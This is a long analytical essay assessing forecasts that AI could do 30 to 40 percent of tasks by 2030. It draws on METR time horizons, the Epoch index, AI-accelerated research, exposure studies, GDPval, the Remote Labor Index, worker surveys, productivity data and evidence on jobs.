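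Those numbers don't show whether AI will have reached human level. The index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and only the differences between them affect the predicted scores. If Epoch AI added 100 to every ability and every difficulty, the predictions would stay the same. METR's measure is anchored to the time people take, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch AI gave up such an anchor to combine so many different tests.

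Epoch AI could have people take the same benchmarks and put their scores on the scale. A chemist and a programmer would presumably get different results, and the scores wouldn't show who was better at running a project or calming an angry customer.

One extra point on the index also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) contrasts this with temperature, where one degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale. He argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A benchmark may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. If he's right, a steady rise in the index doesn't prove steady progress, and a faster rise doesn't prove that progress has sped up.

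### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR itself rejects the idea that a model with an eight-hour horizon could do any job. Its human testers are new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. Someone who already knows the project would often finish sooner, so a 27-hour task may take an experienced employee much less than 27 hours.

Ordinary jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, because they involve other people, unclear goals and results that no program can grade. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check.

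In internal data, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks. This suggests a 50 percent horizon of roughly two and a half hours, about a tenth of METR's top figure. From there, agents would reach one-year tasks by October 2029 at the faster rate or July 2032 at the slower one.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much wider gap at 80 percent success. He compares time horizons on real work at OpenAI with estimates that analysts derive from the Epoch index. For the best models of September 2026, he puts the derived horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's figure must therefore be about 12 minutes, and Google's would be about nine minutes.

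Part of that gap comes from the conversion. METR's November measurement was 27 hours at 50 percent success, which suggests no more than about five hours at 80 percent. OpenAI's 12 minutes is 13 to 25 times shorter. That difference is still a serious problem for anyone who reads METR's chart as a forecast about jobs. If the trend starts from 12 minutes, AI would reach 80 percent success on one-year tasks in November 2030 at the faster rate and in 2034 at the slower one.

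Naam also argues that the horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continued, even the 2034 date could be too early. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI's researchers gave agents longer and more demanding assignments during the year. Some of those assignments may also have been impossible. If one in ten can't be done by anyone, an agent must succeed on 89 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall.

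Low reliability could delay automation even where models have long horizons. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require a very large number of very short tasks. If the curve for today's best model were as steep as GPT-5's, its 27-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability would shrink to about six minutes at 99 percent. This estimate is rough because it relies on the part of the curve with the least data.

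METR leaves failed human attempts out of its timings, and ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A company doesn't need 99 percent reliability from an agent if a colleague can check the work quickly. Most jobs don't involve year-long tasks, so a model with a horizon of days could take over much of a job if it had the necessary context.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In a field where the horizon is about 16 minutes today, a hundredth of the one for software, AI would be able to do one-year tasks in autumn 2030 at the faster rate and in 2034 at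 the slower one.

Driving is physical work, but it is unusually well suited to this kind of measurement. No similar record exists for nursing or for wiring old houses. The strong reading of Altman's forecast includes such work, so even a perfect extrapolation from software wouldn't show that the forecast is right in that sense.

### AI that speeds up AI research

All these dates assume a constant doubling time, which recursive self-improvement could shorten. Agents write code, run experiments and find better ways to train models. The resulting models are better research agents, which speeds up the next round. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which this process compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months.

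The process speeds up only if each round improves the AI agents doing the research by more than the remaining problems get harder. If the easy discoveries run out faster than the agents improve, AI can do a growing share of the research while progress slows.

There is good evidence that AI already helps with the work. At OpenAI, several teams that held sessions to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements. Agents also complete 79 percent of their assignments to check on training runs, according to Udinmwen. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

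The best outside estimate of the overall effect is METR's, which also relies on internal data from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

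Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, quote METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of a doubling, in multiplicative terms, is 2^0.8. This led all of them to expect fully automated AI research in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

The public can't check much of this. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

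One public graph shows Anthropic's models rising by about 29 points a year on a version of the Epoch index, roughly double the usual pace. dprkay (2026) redrew it in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. In that case, part of the doubling came from building a bigger model, which Anthropic can't repeat every few months. As Lewis argues, index points also don't have a fixed size, so any estimate of the speedup depends partly on the scale.

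### What could hold the research back?

Work that agents can't do limits how much they can speed up research. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous. The other half still takes as long as before, so research can go at most twice as fast. If AI made 80 percent of the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, research would go about 3.6 times as fast.

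Anthropic's eightfold increase in code seems to exceed that limit. If research needed code and everything else in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half the time, then cutting coding time to zero could at most have doubled the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers must therefore be writing more code for each result, or longer code. A participant in a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, described a likely reason. When code takes little effort to write, a team can test more product ideas, but good ideas turn up about as often as before.

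Computing power is a harder limit. An AI researcher can design an experiment in minutes, but training the model to test it may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A million AI researchers would have to share those chips. Small experiments use fewer chips, but as Davidson argues, some of the most valuable methods show their full benefit only in very large runs. Electricity shortages could tighten this limit from about 2028.

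Agents can reduce the problem by choosing better experiments and stopping failed runs early, which may be why METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic. But research there is going about twice as fast, and a serious bottleneck could still appear if it went ten times as fast.

The recent doubling time already includes whatever help AI gave researchers in 2025 and 2026, so adding METR's estimated doubling of progress on top would count that help twice. Future doubling times depend on whether that help grows faster than the obstacles. If each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the 50 percent horizon would reach a working year in April 2028 instead of October 2028. If each took 10 percent longer, it would get there in April 2029. Even if each took 20 percent longer, it would get there in January 2030. These dates apply only to software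 tasks with checkable answers.

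## What share of the economy's tasks could AI do?

When Altman said he could imagine AI doing 30 to 40 percent of today's tasks, he meant work that AI would actually do, rather than work it is able to do. Current models can probably help with 40 percent or more of the work in the US economy, but can do only about 15 to 30 percent of it alone.

Any such percentage depends on whether it measures the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn for them, and Altman didn't say which he meant. He also didn't say whether a person could help the AI. His remark in *When Sam Altman Predicts a ‘Superintelligence’ Might Arrive* that AI can "free up people to do more and different things" suggests he meant AI taking tasks over, not just speeding them up.

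### One AI, three percentages

A hypothetical economy has three workers, who each work 40 hours a week. One is a lawyer who earns $80 an hour, and the other two earn $20 an hour.

| Worker | Tasks AI can do (hours a week) | Tasks AI can't do (hours a week) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Draft contracts (20) | Advise clients (15), appear in court (5) |
| Shop manager | Answer emails (5), update stock records (4), order stock (2) | Serve customers (29) |
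| Care worker | Write up notes (4), plan visits (1) | Wash and feed patients (35) |

AI can do six of the ten tasks, or 60 percent. Those six take 36 of the 120 hours, or 30 percent, and account for $1,920 of the workers' combined $4,800 in wages, or 40 percent. Counting tasks equally gives the care worker's one hour of planning the same weight as the lawyer's 20 hours of drafting. If we weight them by wages, the drafting counts for more than AI's other five tasks combined.

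Now suppose the lawyer has to spend five hours a week correcting the contracts AI drafts. AI still saves 15 hours of expensive work, but it no longer does the drafting alone. The tasks it does alone now take 13 percent of the hours and earn 7 percent of the wages. Someone who counts tasks AI helps with would still report 40 percent of wages.

Hours are probably the fairest unit for Altman's remark, because he was asking how much of people's daily work AI would do. Wages better suit the middle reading of his 2030 forecast, because that reading is about economic value.

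### Rating every task in the economy

Most estimates start from O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor divides about 1,000 occupations into tasks. It lists 17 tasks for software developers, such as fixing errors in existing programs. Researchers have people or AI models judge each task, then add up the results to get a total they call "exposure".

Later research on this question has followed the approach of *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the paper's four authors were affiliated with OpenAI. Human raters and GPT-4 assessed 19,265 tasks, judging whether access to an LLM would halve the time a person needed without lowering the quality. The paper estimated that it would for about 15 percent of tasks, or for 47 to 56 percent if developers built more software around the models. Much of that software didn't exist yet, and the paper didn't predict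 when it would.

Altman's figure falls between those two results, but the results count tasks that a person could do faster with AI, not tasks that AI could take over. Later researchers have blurred this difference. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the test as whether an LLM could do a task as well as an average worker in half the time, without mentioning the person using the LLM.

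Exposure also varies widely around the economy-wide average. On the same scores, it is about 7 percent for construction and mining jobs and 74 percent for computing and mathematical ones, according to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026).

Ratings like these can be little more than guesses. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) points out that when researchers ask a model for a score without giving it evidence, the score depends largely on how strongly the model associates the task with AI. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on this by having a model play a worker who uses a chatbot. The simulated worker breaks the task into steps, estimates how long each takes now and works out how much time the chatbot would save.

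Taking restaurant reservations shows why the steps matter. An older set of rating instructions produced an estimated time saving of 80 to 100 percent for this task. The simulated worker estimated 0 to 25 percent, because a chatbot with no connection to the booking system can't update the waiting list or phone the guests.

Wan and colleagues found that in 46.6 percent of occupations, chatbots could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks. The older method put that at 68.7 percent of occupations. The researchers found savings that large for 7,159 of the 18,796 tasks in the database, or about 38 percent. Nobody timed real workers, so these are still a model's estimates. They may be too low for late 2026, because an agent with access to the booking system could do much of what the chatbot couldn't.

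Researchers have also used working hours and wages to measure how much work AI could do. McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us*, published in November 2025, estimates that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of US working hours, with software doing 44 percent and robots 13 percent. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) measures the wage value of the skills that AI systems can perform.

| Estimate | Unit | What AI has to do | Share |
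|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, LLM alone | Tasks | Halve a worker's time | 15% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, with added software | Tasks | Halve a worker's time | 47 to 56% |
| Wan and colleagues | Tasks | Save a worker a quarter of the time | About 38% |
| McKinsey, software only | Hours | Automate the work in theory | 44% |
| McKinsey, with robots | Hours | Automate the work in theory | 57% |

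Of the figures in the table, only McKinsey's are about replacing a person's effort. They are generous because they include technology that has worked only in a laboratory, and because McKinsey expects that people will still have to guide and check much of the work.

### Asking workers to grade the results

Having AI try a task is a better way to find out whether it can do it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on examples of more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET. People with experience of the work scored the answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would judge them. A score of 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without changes, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better than an average worker's.

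Across all the models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, about 50 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' share of usable answers rose from about 60 percent in spring 2024 to more than 70 percent in summer 2025.

These are shares of only the tasks on which Mertens and colleagues expected an LLM to cut the time needed by at least 10 percent, not of all the economy's tasks. That excluded purely physical work. They also put all the necessary information into the prompt and limited answers to 700 words. The study could include writing a construction manager's safety plan, but not walking around the site to check that people follow it.

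If progress continues at the same pace, Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will give usable answers on 88 to 97 percent of these tasks, and better-than-average answers on 78 to 91 percent. They regard this as the fast end of what is likely, because computing power may not keep growing as it has. Even so, the projection supports the middle reading fairly well for written work.

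### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two other tests compare AI directly with professionals on longer pieces of work. OpenAI published the first, GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in the week of Altman's Berlin interview. GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field compares the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

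In the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did at least as well as the professional 47.6 percent of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). It beat OpenAI's GPT-5, so OpenAI evidently didn't design the test to favor its own models. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

More recent scores comparing AI models with people are hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, doesn't include GDPval results. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses GDPval's tasks but compares current models only with each other. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked narrowly first in November.

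The second test is the Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, in 23 fields from architecture to video animation, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished project. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the freelancer's.

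The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the test came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record at 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the figure at 16.1 percent.

Some of the improvement probably came from giving the agents more time and better tools. In the first round, they had an hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts.

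GPT-5.5 took both tests. It matched or beat the professional on 85 percent of GDPval's tasks and on 6 percent of the freelance projects.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that experts wrote | Projects that clients paid for |
| Usual product | Documents, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, video, audio, graphic design |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
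| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

### Why the scores are so far apart

The freelance projects take about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but that explains little of the gap. Mertens and colleagues found that making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. At that rate, going from 7 hours to 29 would lower the success rate by about 4 points, while the gap is 79 points. Within the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on longer projects than on shorter ones. METR found that length matters much more in software, but few of the freelance projects are like METR's programming tasks.

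The kind of product matters far more. The index's designers chose projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, so the index has many animations, floor plans and product models, whereas most GDPval tasks call for research and writing, which LLMs do best. Models also misread pictures, as Google's tests of simple questions showed, so they can fail to notice and fix errors such as a misplaced wall. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that agents had to use substitutes for programs such as Photoshop that don't run on the test's Linux computers.

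The standard for acceptance may be stricter in practice for the freelance projects, although it is worded nearly the same in both tests and a tie with the professional is enough. A report with one clumsy paragraph can still be the better report, but a client is unlikely to accept an engagement ring with badly shaped prongs, like the one Fable 5 designed. GPT-5.5 failed more seriously on a bathroom renovation. It delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

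Evaluators have to open the files to catch a fault like that. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. A business that relied on AI to check AI's work could also accept work that people would reject.

Low success rates also raise the cost of each successful project. Clients paid an average of about $600 per project, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150, though it often spent less. If it spent the full amount every time, each success would cost about $950, excluding the cost of checking which projects were good. With a 50 percent success rate, that figure would be at most $300.

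Both tests supply everything the worker needs in one brief, so neither measures how well AI copes with missing or confusing information. An employee often has to find the right file, ask a colleague what the client meant and notice that last month's prices are out of date. Brand and Burnham describe a third test, APEX-Agents, which hides the useful documents among irrelevant ones. Its tasks in banking, consulting and law take people only about two hours, yet the best model scored 30 percent in February 2026. The best GDPval score at the time was 74 percent. Some of that difference arose because the makers of APEX-Agents had revised its tasks to be harder for models.

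AI has improved at this kind of work too. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step work in business software, up from 18.1 percent for OpenAI's previous model.

### Physical work

McKinsey estimates that work requiring physical abilities takes up about 35 percent of US working hours. Existing robots could in theory do a bit more than a third of that, or 13 percent of all hours. The other 22 percent involves tasks such as holding something fragile or handling surgical instruments, which require dexterity and awareness of surroundings that machines can't yet match reliably.

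Robots do best in places designed around them, such as car factories and warehouses. As of late 2026, robotaxis are among the few robots that work in public without an operator on board. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 had no obvious counterpart in robotics. OpenAI's long list of results for GPT-6 Astra includes tests of computer use, programming and computer-aided design, but none of handling physical objects.

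The middle reading could come true without robots, but only just. By McKinsey's figures, software could in theory already do 44 percent of work hours. Another 21 percent involve non-physical work that software can't yet do, and 15 of those 21 points require social and emotional skills, such as coaching or negotiating. If AI could do everything except physical and social work, it would cover exactly 50 percent of hours. To do more than half, it would need either some robots or some social skills.

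The strong reading can't come true without much better robots. Even if software could do every hour of non-physical work, software and today's robots together could do only 78 percent of all work hours. Counting wages instead of hours is unlikely to change this, because manual work isn't always badly paid. In McKinsey's figures, the least automatable jobs, many of them in healthcare and building maintenance, pay an average of $71,000 a year, about the same as the most automatable jobs.

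### How much can AI do today?

Estimates of how much work AI could do in the United States, if a person can share the work, run from about 38 to 56 percent of tasks. A reasonable range is 40 to 55 percent of hours. The low end is based on chatbots that can't use a company's own systems, though many agents now can. The high end assumes that companies have built the software to connect AI to those systems.

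The share AI can do alone is harder to estimate because no study has tested it across the economy. For a rough estimate, we can assume that McKinsey's 44 percent of hours is the work software might do, and multiply it by an AI's success rate on a benchmark. The result is 37 percent of all hours using GPT-5.5's score on GDPval, 18 percent using Astra's on AutomationBench, and 7 percent using Fable 5's on the Remote Labor Index.

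The lowest figure is too low for most offices, which produce far more documents than animations. The highest figure is based on the assumption that every worker starts the day with a complete brief. About 15 to 30 percent seems most likely, and the upper half of that range is more plausible because the GDPval and freelance scores predate the autumn's strongest models. The share would be lower worldwide, since poorer countries have more farming and other manual work.

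AI working with a person can already do more than the 30 to 40 percent of tasks that Altman forecast, but his figure was probably still slightly too high in December 2026 for AI working alone.

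## What share is AI doing now, and what has happened to jobs?

Based on workers' reports, AI saves about 2 percent of working hours in the United States and helps with about 7 percent of the work, though current models could probably help with 40 percent or more. Total employment has hardly changed. Young people in the occupations most exposed to AI may be finding it harder to get hired, but economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

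### Who uses AI at work?

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023. The share had risen to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

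Part of that rise comes from a change in the question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so a bakery that used a chatbot to write job adverts might have answered no. The Bureau then began asking about any business function, and the measured share jumped from about 10 percent to 17.3 percent. Only the rise since then, from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in eleven months, is based on the same question throughout. The next figures may not be comparable with these. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that since 19 October an executive order has made the Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI.

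These figures count a two-person shop and a national bank equally. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7 percent used AI in the autumn of 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI the previous winter, or 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees. AI use also differs by industry. In May the rate was 39.7 percent in the information sector and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

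Surveys of executives give higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI. A firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or has one manager who occasionally uses a chatbot to shorten an email. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

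### From users to hours

The share of working hours spent using AI is a better guide to how much work it does than the share of workers who use it. The best regular estimates come from a national survey of US workers. In August 2026, 40.5 percent of workers used generative AI for work, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. They spent 5.3 percent of all working hours using it and saved time equal to 2.1 percent of all working hours.

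In a workforce that put in 100 hours that month, people would have used AI during 5.3 of them. Without AI, they would have needed another 2.1 hours to do the same work. The work that involved AI would then have taken 7.4 of 102.1 hours, or about 7 percent. AI replaced 2.1 of the 102.1 hours, or about 2 percent.

A separate Census Bureau survey from March 2026 gives nearly the same answer. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55 percent of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks, and that 70 percent of those, or 38.5 percent of all workers, had used it in the past week. The table's estimate of how much time they saved uses the middle of each range, with guesses for the people who saved more than four hours and for those whose work took longer.

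| Time saved in the past week | Share of that week's users | Hours assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 25% | 0.5 |
| One to two hours | 31% | 1.5 |
| Three to four hours | 15% | 3.5 |
| More than four hours | 15% | 6 |
| None | 10% | 0 |
| AI made the work take longer | 3% | −1 |

Users save about two hours each on average. Multiplying that by 38.5 percent gives 0.76 hours per worker, or 2 percent of a 38-hour week. If the heaviest users saved ten hours instead of six, the result would be 2.6 percent.

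Both surveys rely on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI, so their agreement doesn't prove that the guesses are right. The surveys also miss work that AI does with no employee involved. If a company's chatbot handles a thousand customer calls overnight, no worker will report saving that time.

AI companies' usage records cover some of the work AI now does. Businesses use Anthropic's programming interface to build Claude into their own software. In September 2025 Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts samples of the company's traffic by task, found that 77 percent of use through this interface consisted of handing tasks over to Claude.

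Such records can't show what share of all work AI does, though. In the index's first report (February 2025), 37 percent of conversations concerned computing and mathematical work, which employs about 3 percent of US workers. OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that by June 2025 about 73 percent of messages from ordinary users were unrelated to work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifying chats tends to put too many of them into generic activities common to many occupations. If unattended AI systems did an amount of work equal to the time employees report saving with AI, the two together would still be only about 4 percent of all work.

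Time savings from AI are growing, but more slowly than AI's abilities. They rose from 1.41 percent of work hours in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.17 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). If they keep rising by half a percentage point a year, they will reach a little over 4 percent by the end of 2030. If they keep growing by a third each year, they will reach 8 percent by then and 30 percent in about 2035. Agents that work unattended could make AI's actual share of work rise much faster, but this survey is poorly suited to detecting that.

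### Why does use lag behind ability?

The same research team asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their tasks they regularly used AI for. For more than 40 percent of tasks, at least a fifth of the workers who do the task use AI for it, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). That share reaches half for fewer than 3 percent of tasks. It is highest, at 61.3 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information.

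Estimates of what AI can do explain only about half of the variation in use between occupations. Estimates based on job content predict that 61 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, but only 16.8 percent do. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes probably limit their use. Almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about double the predicted rate, perhaps because they also have to plan, look things up and write to customers.

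Exposure scores are even worse at predicting which individuals use AI. People doing nearly the same work vary widely in their use of it, and age, sex and education explain little of this variation. Experience seems to matter more, since people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. This suggests use would keep spreading for years even if the models stopped improving.

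### How automated tasks become output

Economists use a simple approximation to turn a share of tasks into a gain for the whole economy:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

The gain is in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. Each task counts in proportion to its economic value. If AI cuts the cost of a tenth of all work by a fifth, the economy can produce about 2 percent more with the same resources.

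The economist Daron Acemoglu applied this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could affect roughly 20 percent of tasks and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27 percent. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the saving on the total cost of those tasks is 14.4 percent. The gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66 percent over ten years.

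The table also applies the formula to 35 percent, the middle of Altman's range, and to the workers' reports from August 2026.

| Case | Share of tasks | Average cost saving | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Workers' reports, August 2026 | 7% | 15% | 1.1% |
| Altman's range, with Acemoglu's saving | 35% | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| Altman's range, with 90% of labour costs removed | 35% | 48% | 17% |

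Acemoglu's figure of 27 percent holds up well, since workers who save 2.1 hours on 7.4 hours of work save 28 percent of their time. His estimate of the share of tasks already looks too low, although the hours in which people use AI aren't quite the same as the tasks for which it is profitable.

The last row is closest to what Altman described in Berlin, which was AI taking over tasks. If AI reached that level by the end of 2030, it would add about 4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, an increase that would almost certainly be visible in economic statistics. With Acemoglu's smaller saving, it would add about 1.2 points a year, which would still be a boom by recent standards.

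The formula is least reliable for changes this large, because it assumes AI has only a small effect on wages, prices and what people buy. It also counts only tasks that already exist, so it leaves out the benefits of new ones. Spreadsheets, for example, made bookkeeping cheaper, but they also let people test dozens of business plans that nobody would have worked out by hand.

The formula's most important omission is probably faster science. Making a task cheaper raises output once, but faster research can raise it every year. If AI increased annual growth from 2 to 2.5 percent, the economy would be about 5 percent larger after ten years than otherwise, the same gain as in the table's third row. This could happen even if AI did only a tiny share of the economy's tasks, and the formula would not show it.

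### What the productivity figures show

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half the rate of the 1995–2004 boom, according to Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026). Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that it had grown by 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019. He guessed that AI had contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period. Growth above the 2010s rate adds up to about 4 percent, so by his estimate AI accounts for about an eighth of the extra growth.

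In November, Furman called the signs of an AI productivity gain "debatable and not large". Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market boom. Most of the equipment is imported, which keeps the first figure low. Both figures measure the effect of extra spending, not work done by AI, and the data centres would have had much the same effect on demand if nobody had yet found a use for them.

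Some economists are more optimistic. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued in February that a productivity "liftoff" had begun, after growth roughly doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He expects productivity to follow a J-curve, falling at first while companies spend time and money learning to use a new technology, then rising as the investment pays off.

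Staff at the Federal Reserve disagree about the cause of the recent growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes it mostly to changes that began before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjustment for how intensively firms use their existing workers and equipment. The timing favours the sceptics, because time savings of 2 percent, most of them recent, can't explain faster growth that began in 2019.

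The J-curve could still describe the next few years. Furman says some companies have hired people to work out how to use AI but have no results yet, most have barely started, and perhaps 10 percent have already made large gains. He expects productivity growth of around 2.5 percent a year, not the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. An extra percentage point a year would add up to about 4 percent by the end of 2030, close to the table's third row.

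Even when AI saves time, output doesn't always increase. If AI lets an office draft twice as many reports but one manager still has to approve them all, most of the extra drafts will wait for review.

### Have jobs disappeared?

In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 2.3 percent said employment had increased, 2.0 percent said it had decreased, and 95.7 percent said it had stayed the same. The answers were almost identical two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

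Those executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the following three years and to raise productivity by 1.4 percent. If Acemoglu's figure for cost savings is right, a 1.4 percent productivity gain implies that AI would affect about 10 percent of tasks. The executives' forecast is much closer to Altman's in direction than in size. Employees at the same kinds of firms expected AI to increase employment slightly.

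Firms may have had little reason to cut jobs so far. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey of US executives that the gains from AI came mainly from new products and higher demand, not from lower costs. Measured gains also lagged behind the gains executives perceived.

Layoff announcements are weak evidence that AI is eliminating jobs. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that large technology companies were using AI as an excuse for layoffs after hiring too many people during the pandemic. An executive at one such company had told him that the company was "right-sizing". But this is Mihov's opinion and one anecdote, and some of the cuts may be due to AI.

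The most worrying evidence concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to compare employment across ages and occupations. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed ones. More experienced workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. The researchers accounted for shocks that hit whole firms, so the result doesn't simply reflect bad years at technology companies. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks employment by age and AI exposure with ADP in its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

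Young workers would plausibly suffer first, because much of what a junior programmer or analyst does is well specified and easy for someone else to check. AI does this kind of work best. Firms can also stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so AI would reduce employment among the young before it caused layoffs.

Other studies cast doubt on how much of the decline AI caused. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* found that these jobs were already getting worse when ChatGPT came out. US interest rates had begun rising sharply months earlier, in early 2022. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no detectable effect of chatbots on pay or hours. It covers only the first two years of chatbots, before agents could do much, and Danish employers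 may behave differently from American ones.

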